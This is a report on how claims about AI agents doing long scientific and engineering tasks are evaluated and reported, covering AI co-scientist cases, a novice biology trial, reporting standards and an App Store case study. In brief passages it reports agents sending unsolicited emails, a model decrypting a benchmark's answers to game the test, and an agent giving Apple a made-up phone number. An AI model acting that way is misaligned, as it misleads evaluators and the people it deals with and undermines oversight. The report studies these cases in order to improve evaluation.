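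De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues then checked the other predictions in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions for uncharacterized proteins* (2025). They found that 135 were not new, because a public protein database already listed them. Another 148 repeated the same very specific functions implausibly often, up to 12 times in one bacterium. Finding these errors required people who knew the biology and the earlier literature and were willing to check hundreds of entries, but it did not require running the model again.

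The biology was sounder in a case from February 2025, when Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested it on a question whose answer they had found but not published. The question was how one family of phage satellites, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting phages, had reached so many species. Their experiments had shown that the satellites take tails from various phages, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. Within two days, the co-scientist ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses.

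The co-scientist had received the team's own 2023 paper, which showed that these satellites steal phage tails to spread. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces were already public, though in separate places. The remaining step was to propose that the tails could come from phages of different species, which was useful but a much smaller step than the headlines implied. Many reports contrasted the co-scientist's two days with the laboratory's years of work, but those years had also gone into proving the idea, which the co-scientist did not do.

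The people who wrote the question already knew the answer and chose which background to include, so they could have steered the system towards it by leaving out facts that pointed elsewhere. A test on a set of questions, including some where the laboratory's first guess had proved wrong, would have shown how often the system's top-ranked hypothesis is correct.

In May 2025, Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, went further by working on a question its makers couldn't answer. It searched the literature for ways to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, proposed experiments for people to carry out, and analysed the results. Its final candidate was ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma, another eye disease. In cultured cells, the drug strengthened a process by which the eye clears waste.

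FutureHouse stated that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. That may be right, but biologists had already studied other drugs of the same type in connection with the disease, so the novelty lies in the specific combination of drug, disease and mechanism. Only a trial in patients, not an effect in cultured cells, can show whether the drug preserves sight.

Robin repeated one part of its work, the data analysis. Several copies of its data-analysis agent examined the same measurements, and Robin combined their conclusions, which guards against a careless analysis. To find out whether Robin would discover useful treatments again, FutureHouse would have to run it on many diseases and test the candidates for each, as Anthropic's binder study did with many targets.

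### A randomized trial with beginners

None of these projects compared people who had AI with similar people who did not, so they cannot show how much difference the AI made to its users. Hong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They wanted to know, for safety reasons, whether language models help beginners acquire skills that could be misused.

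Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biological tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They had published their plan in advance, and the main outcome was whether participants completed the core sequence of tasks. Four people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

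The difference is far too small to be evidence that the models did harm, and it is also only weak evidence that they had no effect. An approximate 95% interval for the effect runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 7, so the models could have doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. With groups of this size, a true doubling from 6.6% would produce a statistically significant result in only about a quarter of trials.

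Because so few people finished, the individual tasks are more informative. The group with language models did better on four of the five, although none of the differences was statistically significant. On the task with the largest gap, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues later combined the tasks in one statistical analysis and estimated that assistance made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, included both a moderate drawback and a large benefit. They concluded that the models had not substantially increased completion of complex laboratory work but probably gave a modest advantage.

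The trial is good evidence against the strong claim that in mid-2025 a beginner with a chatbot could usually complete such work, since about 95% of those who had one did not. Some people had expected much more because of high scores on written biology tests, but the trial showed that these scores did not translate directly into practical success.

The trial provides very little evidence about the models of late 2026 because it did not include them. Newer models may give better advice or spot a mistake from a photograph, and people may have become better at asking for help. It is equally possible that beginners still fail because they lack manual skill, whatever advice they get. The ART search and the binder study do not settle the question either, since experts directed both and trained staff or automated laboratories did the physical work.

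A new trial would need to be larger as well as more recent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Recruiting and supervising that many beginners takes months, and companies are likely to replace the tested models in that time.

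## What a report of a long-task result should contain

Readers could not judge how much Anthropic's scientists had steered the ART search, because the scientists had not published their exact prompts. Such gaps are hard to fill later because testers forget what they changed. Masters and colleagues argue that a set of agent runs is in practice lost if nobody keeps its records. Testers therefore have to collect most of what a reader needs while the agent is still working.

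### What to include, and why

| Item | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model and date | The full model name, its settings and the dates of the run | Treating two models with the same name as one |
| Scaffold | Its name, version and every change from the defaults | Crediting the model with the software's work |
| Prompts | The full text, including messages sent during the run | Missing a hint, or an instruction that caused odd behaviour |
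| Tools and access | Programs, accounts, permissions and internet access | Mistaking a looked-up answer for ability |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, money, time and computer memory | Reading a failure as inability when the agent ran out of something |
| All attempts | Every run, including rehearsals and abandoned runs | Taking the best of twenty runs for a typical one |
| Human interventions | When people helped, why, and what they said or did | Crediting the agent with a person's idea |
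| Grading rule | The pass mark, the grader's version and who judged the work | Comparing scores that measure different things |
| Exclusions | Each run or task left out, with the reason | Raising a success rate by dropping failures |
| Intervals | The success rates that fit the results | Reading one success as a high success rate |
| Transcripts | Where to find them and what the testers removed | Leaving shortcuts and invented data undiscovered |
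| Cost | Money and working hours spent, including on failed runs | Making the result look cheaper than it was |
| Interests | Who paid, who sells the product and what the testers expected | Overlooking choices that favoured one outcome |

The budget and the cost are separate items because an agent may stop long before it reaches its limit. A low cost might mean that the agent finished early or that it gave up.

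Token counts also need a definition. Providers often store text that an agent sends repeatedly, and charge less for processing it again. Some tracking software includes this stored text in the input total, while Anthropic lists it separately. According to Masters and colleagues, the two counts for the same request can differ by a factor of two. On a long task, most of the input may be stored text, because the scaffold may send much of the same history thousands of times.

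A report should give the version of the grading rule, because organisations revise their rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April 2026, ARC-AGI-3 switched from comparing agents with the second-best human tester on each level to comparing them with the median tester. Suppose the second-best person finished a level in 20 actions, the median person needed 30, and an agent needed 40. Because the score squares the ratio of human to agent actions, the agent would have scored 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one. ARC Prize also updated several games that day, so scores from March and May may be based on different tasks as well as different grading rules.

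### One set of runs, several scores

Software often excludes runs silently. Masters and colleagues audited 50 code repositories and rated how each one handles attempts that crash, time out or produce an answer the grader cannot read. The ratings run from 0, for showing such failures next to the score, to 3, for letting a failure change the headline number unnoticed.

No repository earned a 0. Nine entries received a 1 because they recorded failures somewhere but not beside the score. Another 31 received a 2 because they dropped or converted failures without a visible count, and 11 received a 3. One repository handles two kinds of test differently and has a rating for each, which brings the total to 51 entries.

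Two of these repositories treat crashes in opposite ways. The code for WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, averages only the attempts that reached the scoring step. The code for aider, a coding agent, counts crashed attempts as failures. If an agent succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts and 10 others crashed, the first method would give 40/90, or 44%, and the second would give 40%. If most of the crashes happened on the longest tasks, the first method would also make the test easier.

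Budget limits can have the same effect. Masters and colleagues audited a version of SWE-agent, a scaffold for software repair, that could remove attempts from the file it sends for grading if they had stopped early, for example because they cost too much. An agent that hit its budget limit on every hard task might then look better than one that finished those tasks but got them wrong.

Masters and colleagues also measured the effect on published results. Two teams had tested the same version of GPT-4o on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, one with SWE-agent and the other with a scaffold called Agentless. SWE-agent had submitted no solution for 50 problems, and Agentless had submitted none for four. Agentless led by 15.6 percentage points if a missing solution counted as a failure, and by 13.3 points if only submitted solutions counted. These gaps fit about 116 successes for SWE-agent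 and 194 for Agentless:

| Rule | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count missing solutions as failures | 116/500 = 23.2% | 194/500 = 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Exclude missing solutions | 116/450 = 25.8% | 194/496 = 39.1% | 13.3 |

Counting missing solutions as failures suits someone who needs the software repaired. Excluding them from the score could suit a researcher who wants to know how good the agent's solutions are when it produces one. A report that gives the numbers of correct, incorrect and missing solutions lets readers calculate the score either way.

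The largest change came from MLE-Bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions. The same stored entries had a pass rate of 34.2% if an entry only had to beat the median competitor, and 13.3% if it had to earn a gold medal. Masters and colleagues correctly present this 20.9-point difference as an effect of the reporting rule, but the two rules also measure different achievements. Either figure would be fine if reported with its pass mark. The SWE-bench example is smaller but more troubling, because a report could describe both gaps simply as the difference in success rate.

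Some scores are less sensitive. Changing how the software ran and read answers moved scores by only 0.6 points on HumanEval and 1.0 point on GPQA, a set of science questions. Masters and colleagues expect bigger effects on longer tasks because testers have more to decide, such as what counts as an attempt and how much credit to give partial work.

Masters and colleagues deliberately chose repositories of several kinds for the audit, so its results do not estimate how common the problem is elsewhere. Fifteen of the 50 are frameworks for training models, whose numbers do not always end up in a public claim about an agent. A researcher using any of the 50 could also count the failures by hand and publish the total, but the audit shows that one who relies on the software's default output will probably not see it.

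### The standards available

No single standard covers all thirteen items. The closest fit for long tasks is a set of six recommendations that Kapoor and colleagues drew from CRUX #1 and their survey of similar projects:

1. State which ability the test measures and what a success would imply.
2. Allow people to help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they do so.
3. Analyse the transcripts and publish them.
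4. Monitor the run as it happens, for example with a second agent that flags unusual behaviour.
5. Hold dry runs first.
6. Report the cost along with the result.

The fourth recommendation is partly a response to the AI Village, a project in which several agents share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Its agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Live monitoring could stop such behaviour sooner, but if a warning leads a person to correct the agent, the report should also record that correction as an intervention.

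None of the six recommendations covers the number of attempts, so a team could follow all six when reporting one successful run and not mention nineteen failed ones. Elsewhere in the same paper, Kapoor and colleagues favour reporting success per dollar or pass@k where feasible, and both require the number of attempts.

Masters and colleagues propose a **rollout card**, a package of records that accompanies a published score. A rollout is a run. The card contains the task, the agent's actions, the environment's responses, the files produced, the timing and any failures. It also gives the rule for turning these records into a score and lists what the rule left out. This would make dropped runs visible, though Masters and colleagues acknowledge that it would not prevent selective reporting. A team could still make cards only for its best runs.

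In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi proposed a shorter form with five groups of fields, covering the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. It covers versions and dates well. Its template has no field for human interventions, which are common on long tasks though rare on benchmarks, but adding one would be easy.

ARC Prize verifies only scores from its hidden test set, because scores reported by companies or third parties often differ in their choice of tasks and prompts (ARC Prize, 2025). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that hiding the tasks reduces the risk that models have trained on them or that developers have tuned a system to them.

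The remaining three standards come from safety research and government. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, covers the chemical and biological tests that companies describe when they release a model. A company following it explains why a test is relevant to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's best performance, and how the results compare with human scores. NIST's *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft from January 2026, gives advice on choosing and running a benchmark and reporting the results. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has a safety chapter for companies whose models could pose large-scale risks. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs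 from each relevant evaluation.

| Standard | Main requirements | Whom it binds | How anyone checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUX recommendations | A clear claim, a record of human help, transcripts, monitoring, dry runs and cost | Nobody, though the CRUX team follows them as its own norms | Readers compare the report with the transcripts |
| Rollout cards | Full records, the scoring rule and a list of omissions | Nobody | Readers recalculate the score |
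| Moghadasi and Ghaderi's form | Versions, settings, dates, costs and failure counts | Nobody | A script checks that the fields are complete |
| ARC Prize's testing policy | Official tests on hidden tasks | ARC Prize itself | ARC Prize runs the tests and publishes its policy for outsiders to audit |
| STREAM | Details of chemical and biological tests in model reports | Nobody | Readers compare the model report with the criteria |
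| NIST's draft guidance | Good practice for automated benchmarks | Nobody | No formal check |
| EU Code of Practice | Model reports on large-scale risks, with sample outputs | Companies that sign | The AI Office reviews the reports |

The standards that best fit long tasks are not binding. The EU code is backed by a regulator, but it would not apply to most of the claims that reach the news, because a company's assessment of large-scale risks does not usually cover an agent building a compiler or publishing an app. Companies also send their full reports to the AI Office and publish at most a summary, so other researchers may be unable to check the details.

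A team reporting a long run could combine the existing standards fairly easily. The CRUX recommendations cover the claim and the human help, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's form covers versions and dates, and a rollout card covers failures and exclusions. The team would still have to add details of the number of attempts, the intervals and its own interests.

### How well published reports do

Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, giving each group of fields 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight agent-benchmark papers averaged 0.38, and the four papers on older, static tests averaged 0.66. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers at 0.70, partly because it includes a table with counts for five ways a run can end. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest at 0.20. None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models.

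The cost fields lowered the agent papers' average substantially. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold fields, which apply only to agents, pulled it down, but the agent papers averaged 0.44 on those fields, and leaving them out would lower the overall average slightly, to 0.36.

The scoring was also inconsistent in places. A paper on MBPP, a set of programming problems, earned full marks for cost because it reported the computing used for training. The SWE-bench paper reported training time but scored zero because it gave no cost for running the models. A second auditor would probably have caught this. The scores measure disclosure, so a careful experiment could score badly if its write-up left out details. Several of the papers are years old, and newer reports may score higher.

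System cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its tests, would be more useful to audit. No study appears to have checked their long-task claims against a list like the one above. The closest evidence is the *2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer and colleagues, which covers 30 agents already in use. Only four had a system card specific to the agent, and 25 disclosed no internal safety results. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because it may describe tests in a different scaffold from the one customers use. The index covers safety information in general, so it cannot show how accurately companies report long runs.

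### When disclosure causes harm

Some good reasons for withholding information conflict with the reader's need to check a result.

A transcript usually contains the task and often a correct solution, so future models may train on them if testers put it online. This seriously harms a benchmark meant for years of use, but matters less for a single long task. Kapoor and colleagues already consider runs a year apart not comparable, so a team that has finished with a task loses little by publishing everything.

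The Holistic Agent Leaderboard encrypts the transcripts it releases, which keeps ordinary web-scraping software from collecting readable text. But researchers need a way to decrypt them, and an agent may find it too. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking the web-research test BrowseComp, had worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Testers can keep the key private and give it to researchers who apply, but then the testers decide who may check their work.

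Testers can also delay publishing logs, as Kirgis and colleagues did with the TabPFN logs. This works well if they announce a release date, because otherwise the delay may never end.

**Dangerous details.** A transcript of a successful cyberattack could help someone repeat it, and a biology transcript might include instructions that testers don't want to spread. Testers can remove the dangerous passages and say what they removed. A rollout card has labels for a full transcript, a redacted one, one with restricted access, a partial view, and a description only. Readers can see from the label that something is missing, but the missing passage may be the one in which a person gave the decisive hint.

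An outside auditor with access to records the public cannot see could count the attempts, compare the recorded interventions with the transcript and regrade the output, then publish only the conclusions. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, so they need to know who chose and paid the auditor, what the auditor was allowed to see, and whether the company could block publication. Restricted access can also prevent an audit. Masters and colleagues identified 91 public releases of agent records while preparing their study, but access controls kept them from inspecting the contents of two.

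Auditors who run their own tests may also find that a company's terms of service forbid the behaviour they need to test. Kapoor and colleagues ask developers to give outside testers early access to models and a legal "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith testing that breaks those terms. This would help auditors, but developers would still control access.

A company may not want competitors to copy its prompt or scaffold. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's form accepts a hash of the prompt, a fingerprint computed from the text, in place of the prompt itself. If the company later shows the prompt to an auditor, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. Until then, nobody can tell from the hash whether the prompt contained a hint.

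Transcripts can also include passwords, private emails and the names of people who dealt with the agent. Testers have to remove these before publishing a transcript. They can replace each one with a label such as "password" so that readers can still follow the run.

Software can record much of the list automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines of code to each of two existing scaffolds to save a completed form at the end of every run. They estimate that once a team has installed the code, it adds almost no time per result. Their checking script tests only whether the temperature setting is a number, so it would accept an absurd value of 999.

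Automatic records miss what happens away from the computer. They may not include a conversation in which two testers decided to discard a run, or the week somebody spent improving the prompt. A dated notebook is enough to record these. A team without time to write a full report should at least keep the transcripts and the notebook, because it can write the report later but cannot recreate lost records.

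### Rewriting a claim about an iPhone app

A news item about CRUX #1 might read, "An AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in the App Store." This is true but includes almost none of the thirteen items. The table below marks what the sentence left out in the left-hand column and gives a short report of the same run in the right-hand column.

| Left out | Report |
|---|---|
| The limits of the claim | An agent published a simple breathing-exercise app. This establishes that it can be done, not how often an agent would succeed. |
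| Model and date | The model was Claude Opus 4.6, with its adaptive reasoning setting on. The run took place in 2026. [Add exact dates.] |
| Scaffold | The scaffold was OpenClaw. [Add version.] The testers added a subagent that checked outputs and woke the main agent every 5 minutes instead of every 30. |
| Prompts | They told the agent that this was a test, that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and that it could hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. [Add full text.] |
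| Tools and access | It had a virtual Mac with administrator rights, a web browser, and Apple, GitHub and Gmail accounts. |
| Budget | [Add any limits on spending and time.] |
| All attempts | After two dry runs that stopped before submission, the agent made one submission, which succeeded. |
| Human interventions | People acted five times. They restarted OpenClaw, approved the release, dealt with Apple's security dialogs and helped the agent find mislaid credentials. Only the last was due to the agent's own mistake. |
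| Grading rule | Success meant publication in the store. Apple approved the app despite a sound switch that does nothing, a badly formatted picture and a phone number the agent had invented. |
| Exclusions | The testers did not require the agent to set up the developer account or authorise the release, which Apple reserves for people. The count of attempts omits the dry runs. |
| Intervals | One success in one attempt fits any success rate from 2.5% to 100%. |
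| Transcripts | The full logs are public. |
| Cost | The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app. Preparation took another $50 and eight hours of work. |
| Interests | The testers advocate this kind of evaluation. None of them listed Anthropic or Apple as an employer. |

The square brackets mark details missing from Kapoor and colleagues' description of the set-up. The logs may contain some of them, but readers should not have to search ten days of records to find a version number.

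The scaffold entry was the hardest to write because the published accounts differ. In an essay version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues said their only changes to OpenClaw's default set-up were the prompt and deeper access to the virtual Mac. The main text adds the shorter checking interval, and only an appendix note mentions the subagent that verified outputs. That subagent might have caught mistakes that would otherwise have needed human help, so someone repeating the run without it could get a different result.

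The essay counts two errors by the agent, the mislaid credentials and the invented phone number, while the paper's abstract mentions only the one avoidable intervention. Both accounts are accurate, but a reader of the abstract alone would not learn that the agent gave Apple false information.

A headline has no room for the whole table, but one sentence can include the most important conditions: "In its only submission, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw got a simple, slightly faulty app into Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with five human interventions."
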